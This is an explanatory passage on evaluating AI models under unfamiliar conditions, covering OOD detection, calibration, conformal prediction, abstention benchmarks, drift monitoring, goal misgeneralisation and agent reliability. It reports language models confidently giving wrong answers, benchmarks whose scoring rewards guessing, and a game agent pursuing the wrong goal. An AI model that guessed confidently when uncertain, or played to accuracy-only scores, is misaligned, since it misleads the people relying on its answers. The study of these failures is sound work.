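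Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors ordered a certain lab test for 11% of patients at one hospital and 23% at a second. In the first hospital's data, the testing rate among the worst 39% of cases was also 23%, and the model's accuracy on those cases roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison within one health network. Accuracy is also a weak measure here, because only 2.1% of the first hospital's patients had sepsis.

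The worst case can be too pessimistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example in which the worst case found is a clinic that always tests healthy patients and never tests sick ones. The paper proposes that assessors specify more precisely which shifts are plausible. The method is also too optimistic in one respect, because it can only reweight cases in the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that emergency department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

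### Do these relations hold for language models?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models that do unexpectedly well on one unfamiliar test set also do so on another. The task was to judge how two sentences are related, for example whether the second follows from the first. They trained OPT and OLMo2 models on small samples from one dataset and tested them on seven others at many points during training. At each point, they measured how far accuracy on each unfamiliar dataset differed from what the score on the familiar one would predict. This difference is close to effective robustness, except that it compares stages of one training run instead of separate models.

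One study found no general pattern in how models' scores on different test sets correlate. Scores on two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent. After training on 128 examples, the largest OPT model got 96.1% right on familiar data, 86.0% on one unfamiliar test set and 49.7% on another, where guessing would get 50%. A developer who tried only the first unfamiliar set would have thought the model robust. The study covers a single type of task and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the results may differ for the much larger models now in use.

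The search for reversed subsets also worked on text. Among 52,823 online comments that models had to classify as toxic or not, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found 25,000 on which models with higher scores in familiar conditions tended to score lower. None of the 710 language models they used had a design newer than GPT-2, from 2019.

When models that combine images and text were used without further training, their correlations stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00, even on the image subsets that had reversed the relation for other models. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because these models either had no specific training on the "familiar" or the "new" images or may have seen both on the web. Assessors often can't tell which conditions are familiar to a model that has learned from much of the web, and without knowing that, they can't test whether its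 scores in familiar conditions predict its scores in unfamiliar ones.

Confidence thresholds may also fail to transfer between tasks. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the probability that language models assign to their answers with how often the answers are correct. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the two had an almost perfect positive correlation. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the correlation was often negative for models trained only to predict text. Further training mostly made the correlation positive, though it remained weak on IFEval. Across datasets, the correlation tended to be lower where accuracy was lower, so a threshold chosen on a task that a model does well may mislead assessors most on a task that it does badly.

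## How can one tell that a model is misjudging a case it was not built for?

For a single case, assessors can check whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the answer is likely to be wrong, and whether the model abstains, asks a question or hands the case over when it is uncertain. These checks are useful because operators can't use an estimate of the model's average accuracy to identify which of today's cases it is getting wrong.

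Checks for unfamiliar inputs and checks for likely errors can disagree. Suppose a network that sorts photographs into cars and trucks receives a car buried in snow, a blurred picture of an ordinary truck, and a dog. The snowy car is unfamiliar, but the network may still label it correctly. The truck is familiar, but the blur may make the network call it a car. For the dog, both possible answers are wrong. If the network outputs "truck, 51%", the low confidence is a sign of doubt, but the system will still use the answer unless its developers have programmed it to stop at such a low value.

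### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those that score above a threshold. Its detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

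Confidence-based detectors use the classifier's output. The last layer of the network produces a raw score z for each class, called a logit, and a formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

The simplest detector flags a case when the model's largest probability is low. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, but so do logits of 12 and 10, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Some detectors therefore use the largest logit instead, or a sum over all the logits called the energy score.

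Distance-based detectors use the layer before the last, which turns each input into a list of numbers called features. The developers compute the mean μ_c of the features for each class c, and a matrix Σ that describes how widely the features spread around these means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

score(x) = min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where h(x) is the input's feature list. The matrix rescales each direction by its usual spread. If a class has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 5 in another, independent direction, a point 4 units from the mean scores 16 in the first and only 0.64 in the second.

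To build a density-based detector, developers fit a separate model of p(x), which is how likely an input x is under the training distribution. The detector flags an input when p(x) is low.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no method in these families measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Low confidence means that the classifier doesn't clearly favor one of the classes it was trained on. This also happens with ordinary inputs, such as the many ImageNet photographs that show several objects. In the researchers' test, confidence-based detectors separated such photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

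A classifier can also be confident about something it has never seen. Across 14 image classifiers, confidence-based detectors with a false-alarm rate of 5% missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. A model that judged how pairs of sentences relate got 96.3% right on familiar data, but at the same false-alarm rate, its detectors missed over 95% of the pairs from one new dataset and over 92% from another. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would miss 95% of unfamiliar pairs.

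Distance-based detectors fail when the classifier has not learned the features that distinguish the new input from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a task that does not require telling cats from dogs. When they tested the Mahalanobis distance on dogs, the AUROC was 0.537. They also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector could not be trained on the unfamiliar ones. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the two on the harder datasets. Keeping only the most useful directions in the features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

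A good density model doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [P(unfamiliar) / P(familiar)] × [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)]

and the density model supplies only the last denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar inputs that follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones that follow a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model treats inputs far from 0 in either direction as strange, and its AUROC works out at 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 treats larger inputs as always stranger. Its AUROC is 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs in this example happen to be the larger ones.

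The usual remedies helped only partly. Li and colleagues trained one network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of outlier images. This improved detection on most benchmarks but reduced the network's accuracy on familiar classes in altered conditions by more than 10%. They gave another network an extra class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. It assigned bottles and cans to that class but not hamsters, which resemble the porcupines among its known classes. Results improved slowly as models and their training sets grew.

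Another remedy is to compare several versions of the model. The ISO draft describes Monte Carlo dropout, in which the tester runs the same input many times with random parts of the network switched off, and treats stable outputs as a sign of robustness. Li and colleagues object that with enough familiar training data, the plausible versions of a model converge and agree on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

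Their criticism is convincing about detecting a change of distribution. But an assessor looking for misjudgements doesn't need an alarm for the snowy car if the network labels it correctly. The first of the two language datasets poses the same task as the training data, so the model may have answered many of the missed pairs correctly. Confident answers about dogs are the serious problem, because no confidence threshold will catch them.

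### What theory allows

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang studies whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples. Fang uses the usual definition of learnability, which requires that an algorithm with enough data get close to the best achievable result with high probability. Fang derives a condition that must hold for detection to be learnable and proves that it fails in several scenarios.

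Training data may not contain enough information to identify the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 10, and unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly either between 9 and 12 or between −2 and 1. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs are equally common, the best detector flags everything above 9 in the first case and everything below 1 in the second. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are identical in both cases, and an algorithm can't use them to choose between the two detectors. A detector that flags only numbers outside 0 to 10 misses a third of the unfamiliar inputs in either case. The problem disappears if unfamiliar inputs never fall between 0 and 10, because that detector is then right in both cases.

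Fang notes that the conditions behind the impossibility theorems may fail to hold in practice, and gives conditions under which detection is learnable. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for every case the theory covers, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may vary from case to case. Several of the negative results become positive if only non-uniform learnability, the weaker requirement, is needed. This is less reassuring when an assessor faces unforeseen situations, because they can't tell which case applies and so don't know how much data is enough.

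### False alarms when unfamiliar inputs are rare

Even a detector that performs well on a benchmark can be nearly useless in operation, just as most of the screening model's positive results were wrong once few of the people it tested were ill. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 100,000 inputs:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and the detector raises an alarm for 95 of them;
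- 99,900 are familiar, and it raises an alarm for 4,995 of them.

That makes 5,090 alarms, of which 95 are correct, or fewer than 2%. In general, with π for the share of unfamiliar inputs, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

On a benchmark with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If the detector missed 60% of unfamiliar images, as in Li and colleagues' tests, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

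Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the operator can raise the threshold until half the alarms are correct. The detector then raises about 100 alarms per 100,000 inputs but catches only 50 of the 100 unfamiliar ones.

Whether 5,090 alarms are tolerable depends on how much work it takes to check each one. A second camera could check them all automatically, but a person who finds nothing wrong in 98 of every 100 will probably stop looking carefully. On a day when smoke makes 30% of the images unfamiliar, the share of alarms that are correct rises to 89%, provided the detector catches smoke as well as it caught the unfamiliar images in its test.

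### Is the answer likely to be wrong?

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use the example of a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain.

To measure calibration, assessors sort test cases into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

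ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images. For 800 of them its average confidence is 95% and it gets 744 right, or 93%. For the other 200 its average confidence is 65% and it gets 100 right, or 50%. Weighting each gap between confidence and accuracy by its share of the images gives a calibration error of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. The model in this example gets 84.4% of images right. Another model with the same accuracy could report 84.4% confidence for every image and have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the 156 wrong answers.

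Selective prediction tests whether a model's confidence can identify its mistakes. The model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the first model answers only the 800 images in its high-confidence group, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 7%, compared with 15.6% if it answers everything. The second model has to answer all the images or none. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold shows how much accuracy improves as the model declines more cases.

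*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends reporting the abstention rate beside accuracy, since 85% accuracy with abstention on 5% of cases is different from 85% accuracy with abstention on 40%. Both figures depend on the test conditions. In fog, for example, a model might be right on only 70% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate. For example, a clinic might use a network that assigns probabilities to twelve skin conditions from a photograph, and want the set to contain the right condition at least 90% of the time.

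1. The clinic collects 999 photographs with known diagnoses that the network did not train on.
2. For each photograph, it computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, say 0.9.
4. For a new patient, the system outputs every condition whose own score is at most 0.9, which means every condition with a probability of at least 10%.

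The output might be "eczema" for one patient and "eczema or psoriasis" for another, and a doctor can take a large set as a sign that the case needs review. The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same distribution as the 999 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. In general, for n labelled cases and a permitted miss rate α, the clinic sets the cutoff at the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee doesn't require the network to be accurate or calibrated, though a poor network produces larger sets.

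The 90% is an average over all patients. Suppose 90% of the labelled photographs came from a clinic camera and 10% from patients' phones, and the sets contain the right condition for 95% of the clinic photographs but only 45% of the phone photographs. The overall rate is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90%. If the clinic lets patients use the system at home, and half of all photographs come from phones, the rate drops to 70%. The argument about ranks no longer applies, because the new scores come from a different mix and tend to be higher than the old ones.

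Weighted conformal prediction can correct this. The clinic weights each labelled case by how frequent its type is in the new conditions divided by how frequent it was in the old ones. A phone photograph gets a weight of 50/10 = 5 and a clinic photograph gets 50/90 ≈ 0.56. The clinic then lowers the probability a label needs to be included in a set, which makes the sets larger, until the weighted share of sets containing the correct label is 90% again, perhaps with 98% for clinic photographs and 82% for phone photographs.

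This weighting restores the guarantee under covariate shift if the weights are correct. The clinic can estimate them from unlabelled photographs, but errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. If the 999 cases include no phone photographs, there are none to give more weight to. Weighting also can't help if a patient has a thirteenth condition, since no set of the twelve contains the right answer.

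Adaptive conformal prediction does not require the clinic to know how the data have changed. It adjusts the permitted miss rate after every case:

α_next = α_now + γ(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the step. With a target α of 0.1 and γ of 0.01, every miss lowers the permitted rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and every hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine hits. Whatever happens to the data, the average miss rate over T cases stays within (0.9 + γ)/(γT) of the target if the process starts at 0.1. That is 0.9 percentage points for 10,000 cases, but 9 points for 1,000.

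The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so a run of misses can still occur when a new condition begins. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. Electricity companies learn yesterday's demand every morning, but a skin diagnosis may take weeks to confirm.

### Does a language model act on its doubt?

A language model can answer "I don't know", so testers can check directly whether it does so when it should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with questions that have no definite answer, for example because they omit necessary information or rest on a false premise. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Extra training for step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science.

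The benchmark also contains answerable questions, so a model can't score well by always declining. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a sample of 8,220 questions, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. Both kinds are necessary because a model can decline the wrong questions. In an example from *TRAPSBench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro was shown videos of tumbling dice and asked which colour landed face up. It declined to answer when the video showed the result, and confidently answered "Blue" when the question was unanswerable.

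A model may fail to abstain because it has no signal of doubt, or because it has one and doesn't act on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable, even when they answer an unsolvable one. According to *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a model's uncertainty about its answer is separate from whether the question can be answered, so developers can't handle both with a single uncertainty threshold.

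Tests of this kind often use invented subjects because researchers can easily be sure that no model has learned about them. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on concepts that don't exist reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. This supports using invented concepts to study gaps in knowledge, but it doesn't show how a model will behave in an unfamiliar working condition, such as when a tool is broken.

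### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame part of the problem on how developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave minimal credit.

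Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points. A model that is right with probability p gains by answering only if

p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L)

With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer, a model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above 50%, 75% and 90%, respectively. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

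An experiment meant to show how accuracy scores discourage caution gave four models 4,326 short factual questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives percentages of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
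| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

With the safeguard, GPT-5's share of wrong answers fell by 30 points and its share of right answers fell by 7. Most users would welcome that change, but the model would score lower on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers.

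The experiment also shows that telling models about the penalty doesn't make them abstain often enough. When the questions stated terms equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models abstained more but still had negative scores, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score with a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the model's answers were wrong, although it should have answered only when it was over 75% sure. The incentive may still matter during training, when developers can reward abstention directly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* includes a sentence in the prompt about the level of risk, which indicates how much reward the model will get for abstaining.

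### Newer models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions that penalises wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

On the current version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and so gets about 12% wrong. That is low compared with the models in the table above, though the questions differ. But on the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

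Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third lowest, 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't require much knowledge, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions, and abstention has not improved steadily from one model to the next. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on the benchmark than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50% because it answers more often when it is uncertain. Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The company also reports that its Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score.

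Users see only the wording of an answer, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, both complete and with the main subject removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

The models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Their selective risk rose from 39.1% on complete questions to 52.0% on incomplete ones. They stated their assumptions or pointed out that something was missing in only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions.

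Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so hedging is a weak sign of error, with an AUROC of only 0.56. The test may have made the models look worse than they would in ordinary use, because the researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may discourage hedging, and turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting.

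### Watching for drift after release

Once a system is in use, its operator can pool many cases and look for changes across them. The purpose, according to the ISO draft, is to check that the domain of use is still compatible with the validated domain. Even without labels, the operator can track the inputs and the model's answers, confidence and abstention rate.

Pooling alarms over many images makes a weak detector more useful. Suppose the detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% sees 10,000 familiar images a day. It should raise about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 22 if the images are independent. If 1% of the images become unfamiliar, the expected number rises to 590, about four standard deviations higher, so the operator will notice the change even though most individual alarms are still false. If only 0.1% become unfamiliar, the expected number rises to 509, which is within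 normal daily variation. Consecutive images from one camera resemble each other, so real counts vary more and the operator needs a larger rise to be sure that the images have changed.

Changes in the model's answers can reveal label shift. The screening model, with its detection rate of 90% and false-positive rate of 10%, flags 50% of patients in the specialist clinic but only 10.8% of people in the general population. The operator would see the drop within days and could even estimate the new share of ill people:

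(share flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate) = (0.108 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 1%

The estimate assumes that the model classifies ill and healthy people as accurately as before. If the false-positive rate has actually fallen to 9%, the real share of ill people is about 2.2%, and one can't detect the mistake from the unlabelled results.

Operators also compare the distribution of each input attribute with its distribution at the time of testing. A common measure is the population stability index:

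PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose dark images rise from 10% to 20% of the total, medium ones fall from 60% to 50%, and bright ones stay at 30%. The index is 0.088. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means that nothing important has changed, yet a model that fails on dark images now fails twice as often. More sensitive tests can flag changes that don't matter. With a million images on each side, a shift in average brightness of one hundredth of a standard deviation is highly statistically significant but probably harmless. An operator who tests 50 attributes a day, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, can expect two or three false alarms a day.

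Monitoring without labels misses concept drift and rare inputs that the model gets wrong with full confidence. Operators therefore need labels for some recent cases, including ones that raised no alarm, because otherwise they never see what the detector overlooked.

Random checks of the cases that raise no alarm can find common failures but usually miss rare ones. In the base-rate example, 94,910 inputs raise no alarm, and 5 of them are unfamiliar inputs that the detector missed. If the operator labels 1,000 of the 94,910 at random, the chance of finding even one of the five is about 5%.

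## How are agents assessed when the task itself is new to them?

The detectors and spot checks described so far mostly judge one case at a time. An agent, such as a robot or a language model that operates a computer, chooses a series of actions and may take hundreds of them before anyone can tell whether it succeeded.

### Mistakes over many steps

Suppose a task takes 100 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The agent then completes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is 90% if p is 99.9% but 37% if p is 99%. A tolerance of one percentage point per step is therefore too loose for this task, because a drop of 0.9 points turns a useful agent into one that usually fails.

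Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If an agent with 99% success per step repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of about 37%. Assessors therefore need to know whether the agent still notices its mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, which single-step tests don't measure.

An agent's steps aren't independent, because each action affects what it sees next. For example, a delivery robot might learn from recordings of a skilled operator who always kept to the middle of the corridor. On a slippery floor, the robot drifts towards the wall and sees it from closer than in any recording. It then steers worse and drifts further. Recorded test data would not reveal this problem, because it doesn't include the situations the robot's own mistakes lead to, so assessors have to let the robot drive.

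### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies another way that agents that learn by trial and error from rewards can fail in new conditions. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts capably but earns little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward. The X-ray model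 that looks for chest tubes has the same problem.

The success rate alone can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.50% of the time. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and it may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

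Langosco and colleagues define the failure by comparing two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals. The right side is its probability if the agent is an unoptimised device that follows a fixed behaviour. If the path is more probable under the goal explanation and the reward is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers calculated both sides only in a small grid world. For CoinRun they relied on further experiments, which favoured "go right" over "go to the wall".

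Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The original training levels already varied, since a program generated a new layout for each one, but the added variety helped because it separated the coin from the right-hand end. As with the chest tubes, developers have to suspect the confusion before they can change the training to prevent it.

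Sometimes training doesn't settle what the right behaviour would be. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. That is a failure only if the developers cared about the shape rather than the colour. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) investigates whether an agent can avoid such mistakes by asking an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

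### Which part of the interaction changed?

In Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, the classification of shifts starts from a single step of interaction. The world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r:

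p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) p(o | s) p(a | s, o) p(s′ | s, a) p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change separately. The table shows how the researchers changed each one in a small simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles.

| What changes | Factor | Change in the grid experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting conditions | p(s) at the start | The agent starts on the right instead of at the bottom |
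| Observation | p(o &#124; s) | The agent's view is displaced by one cell in each direction |
| Implementation of the agent | p(a &#124; s, o) | The software rounds the numbers it uses to choose an action |
| Dynamics of the world | p(s′ &#124; s, a) | The obstacles start to move |
| Reward | p(r &#124; s, a, s′) | Each move costs more, and hitting an obstacle costs less |

Moving the coin in CoinRun changes the starting conditions, because the coin's position is part of the level's layout when play begins. The taxonomy also classifies changes by when they happen: between training and use, while the agent is already working and learning, or both.

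A robustness claim should therefore state which parts of the interaction changed, how and when they changed, and cover only the combinations tested. Wibowo and colleagues support this rule with published results for two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on a simulated robot hand. Under severe changes of colour, PIE-G lost about 30% of its success rate and SGQN lost 64%. Under severe changes of camera position, PIE-G lost 81% and SGQN lost 43%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers read the starting values off published graphs, but the reversal in which method lost more is too large to be explained by errors in those readings.

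Their grid experiments also support this. Of the five changes, the learning method DQN recovered best from moving obstacles, but these harmed another method, PPO, the most. The experiments used five runs per condition in one toy world, so they are better evidence that rankings can reverse than of which method to use.

Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose a robot starts on the left of a room 70% of the time, and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but its camera image is now mirrored. Its first images still show it on the left 70% of the time, so a monitor that tracks those images would raise no alarm. The fault shows up when the robot moves, because the picture shifts the wrong way.

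Under the taxonomy's rule, assessors can present a claim about unforeseen situations only as an argument, not as a test result.

### Changes before and during a robot's task

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies this distinction in timing to robot arms. It builds on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Several robot policies, the models that turn camera images and instructions into movements, succeed at more than 95% of the original tasks. But in some trials, policies made the same grasping movement after the researchers removed the object, or followed nearly the same path when given meaningless tokens as the instruction.

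The benchmark has 22 static shifts, which the researchers set before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur while it is working. For example, a basket may be in an unusual place from the beginning, or move when the robot is halfway to it. The researchers set aside eight of LIBERO's 40 tasks for evaluation and applied every shift that made sense for each task, which gave 335 test cases. They reviewed videos of all the cases in six rounds to check that the tasks were still possible, then tested 17 policies. The table gives the success rates of six of them.

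| Policy | No shift | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 64.6% | 33.9% | 36.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |

Across all 17 policies, success rates fell by an average of 32.1 percentage points under static shifts and 26.5 under runtime shifts. FastWAM did better than π0.5 without shifts but worse under either type of shift.

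The two lists contain different shifts, so one can't conclude from them that runtime changes are easier. Closely matched pairs gave mixed results. LingBot-VA succeeded 56.7% of the time when the place where it had to put the object was unusual from the start, but only 29.2% when that place changed during the task. With camera changes, it succeeded 6.3% of the time when the change came before the start and 60.8% when it came during the task, perhaps because the robot had already completed much of the task by the time the camera moved.

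The averages also don't show near-total failures on individual shifts. Under the one static shift that affects how the robot carries out its actions, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded at most 5% of the time, while X-VLA reached 71.7% and LingBot-VA 86.7%. For a buyer whose robots will face that shift, these results are more useful than the average.

Policies did even worse when shifts were combined. Under two of the static shifts separately, π0.5 succeeded 70.0% and 92.5% of the time. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65% of the time under both together, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other policies scored between 9% and 13% on the same combination. The similarity of these scores is a little suspicious. Succeeding on just one of the eight tasks would give 12.5%, so the combination may make the other seven nearly impossible for any current policy.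 If so, the scores would reflect the difficulty of those tasks more than differences between the policies.

Pausing after a runtime shift raised the success rates of four out of five policies by 19 to 28 points, probably because some disturbances pass by themselves. It lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by 16 points. Replaying the movements from an undisturbed run lowered the success rates of all five. Pausing is therefore a sensible fallback for some policies but harmful for others, so it needs testing like any other behaviour.

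The researchers also further trained π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks, with five kinds of shift. On the evaluation tasks, its average success under those kinds of shift rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Success rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the robot's path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with altered cameras. The training improved performance on new tasks, but the experiment did not test new kinds of shift, because the same five kinds appeared in training and evaluation.

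### One success or eight

Many benchmarks let an agent try each task once, but a company that gives an agent the same task every morning needs it to succeed every time. If each run independently succeeds 90% of the time, the probability that eight runs all succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is almost 100%, so a score that counts the best of eight attempts is a poor measure of reliability in daily use.

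Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly in reliability. Suppose one agent always completes the same 90 of 100 tasks and fails the other ten, while another has a 90% chance of completing each task on every run. Both average 90%, but if each task is run eight times, the first agent completes 90 tasks in all eight runs and the second about 43. The first is also easier to manage, because its users can learn which ten tasks not to give it.

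Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks. GAIA contains research tasks that require web browsing and files, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. For a task on which a share p of the runs succeeds, their measure of consistency is

C = (2p − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. Five successes out of five give 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so the measure makes sense only beside the success rate. With five runs it is also generous to erratic agents: one that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

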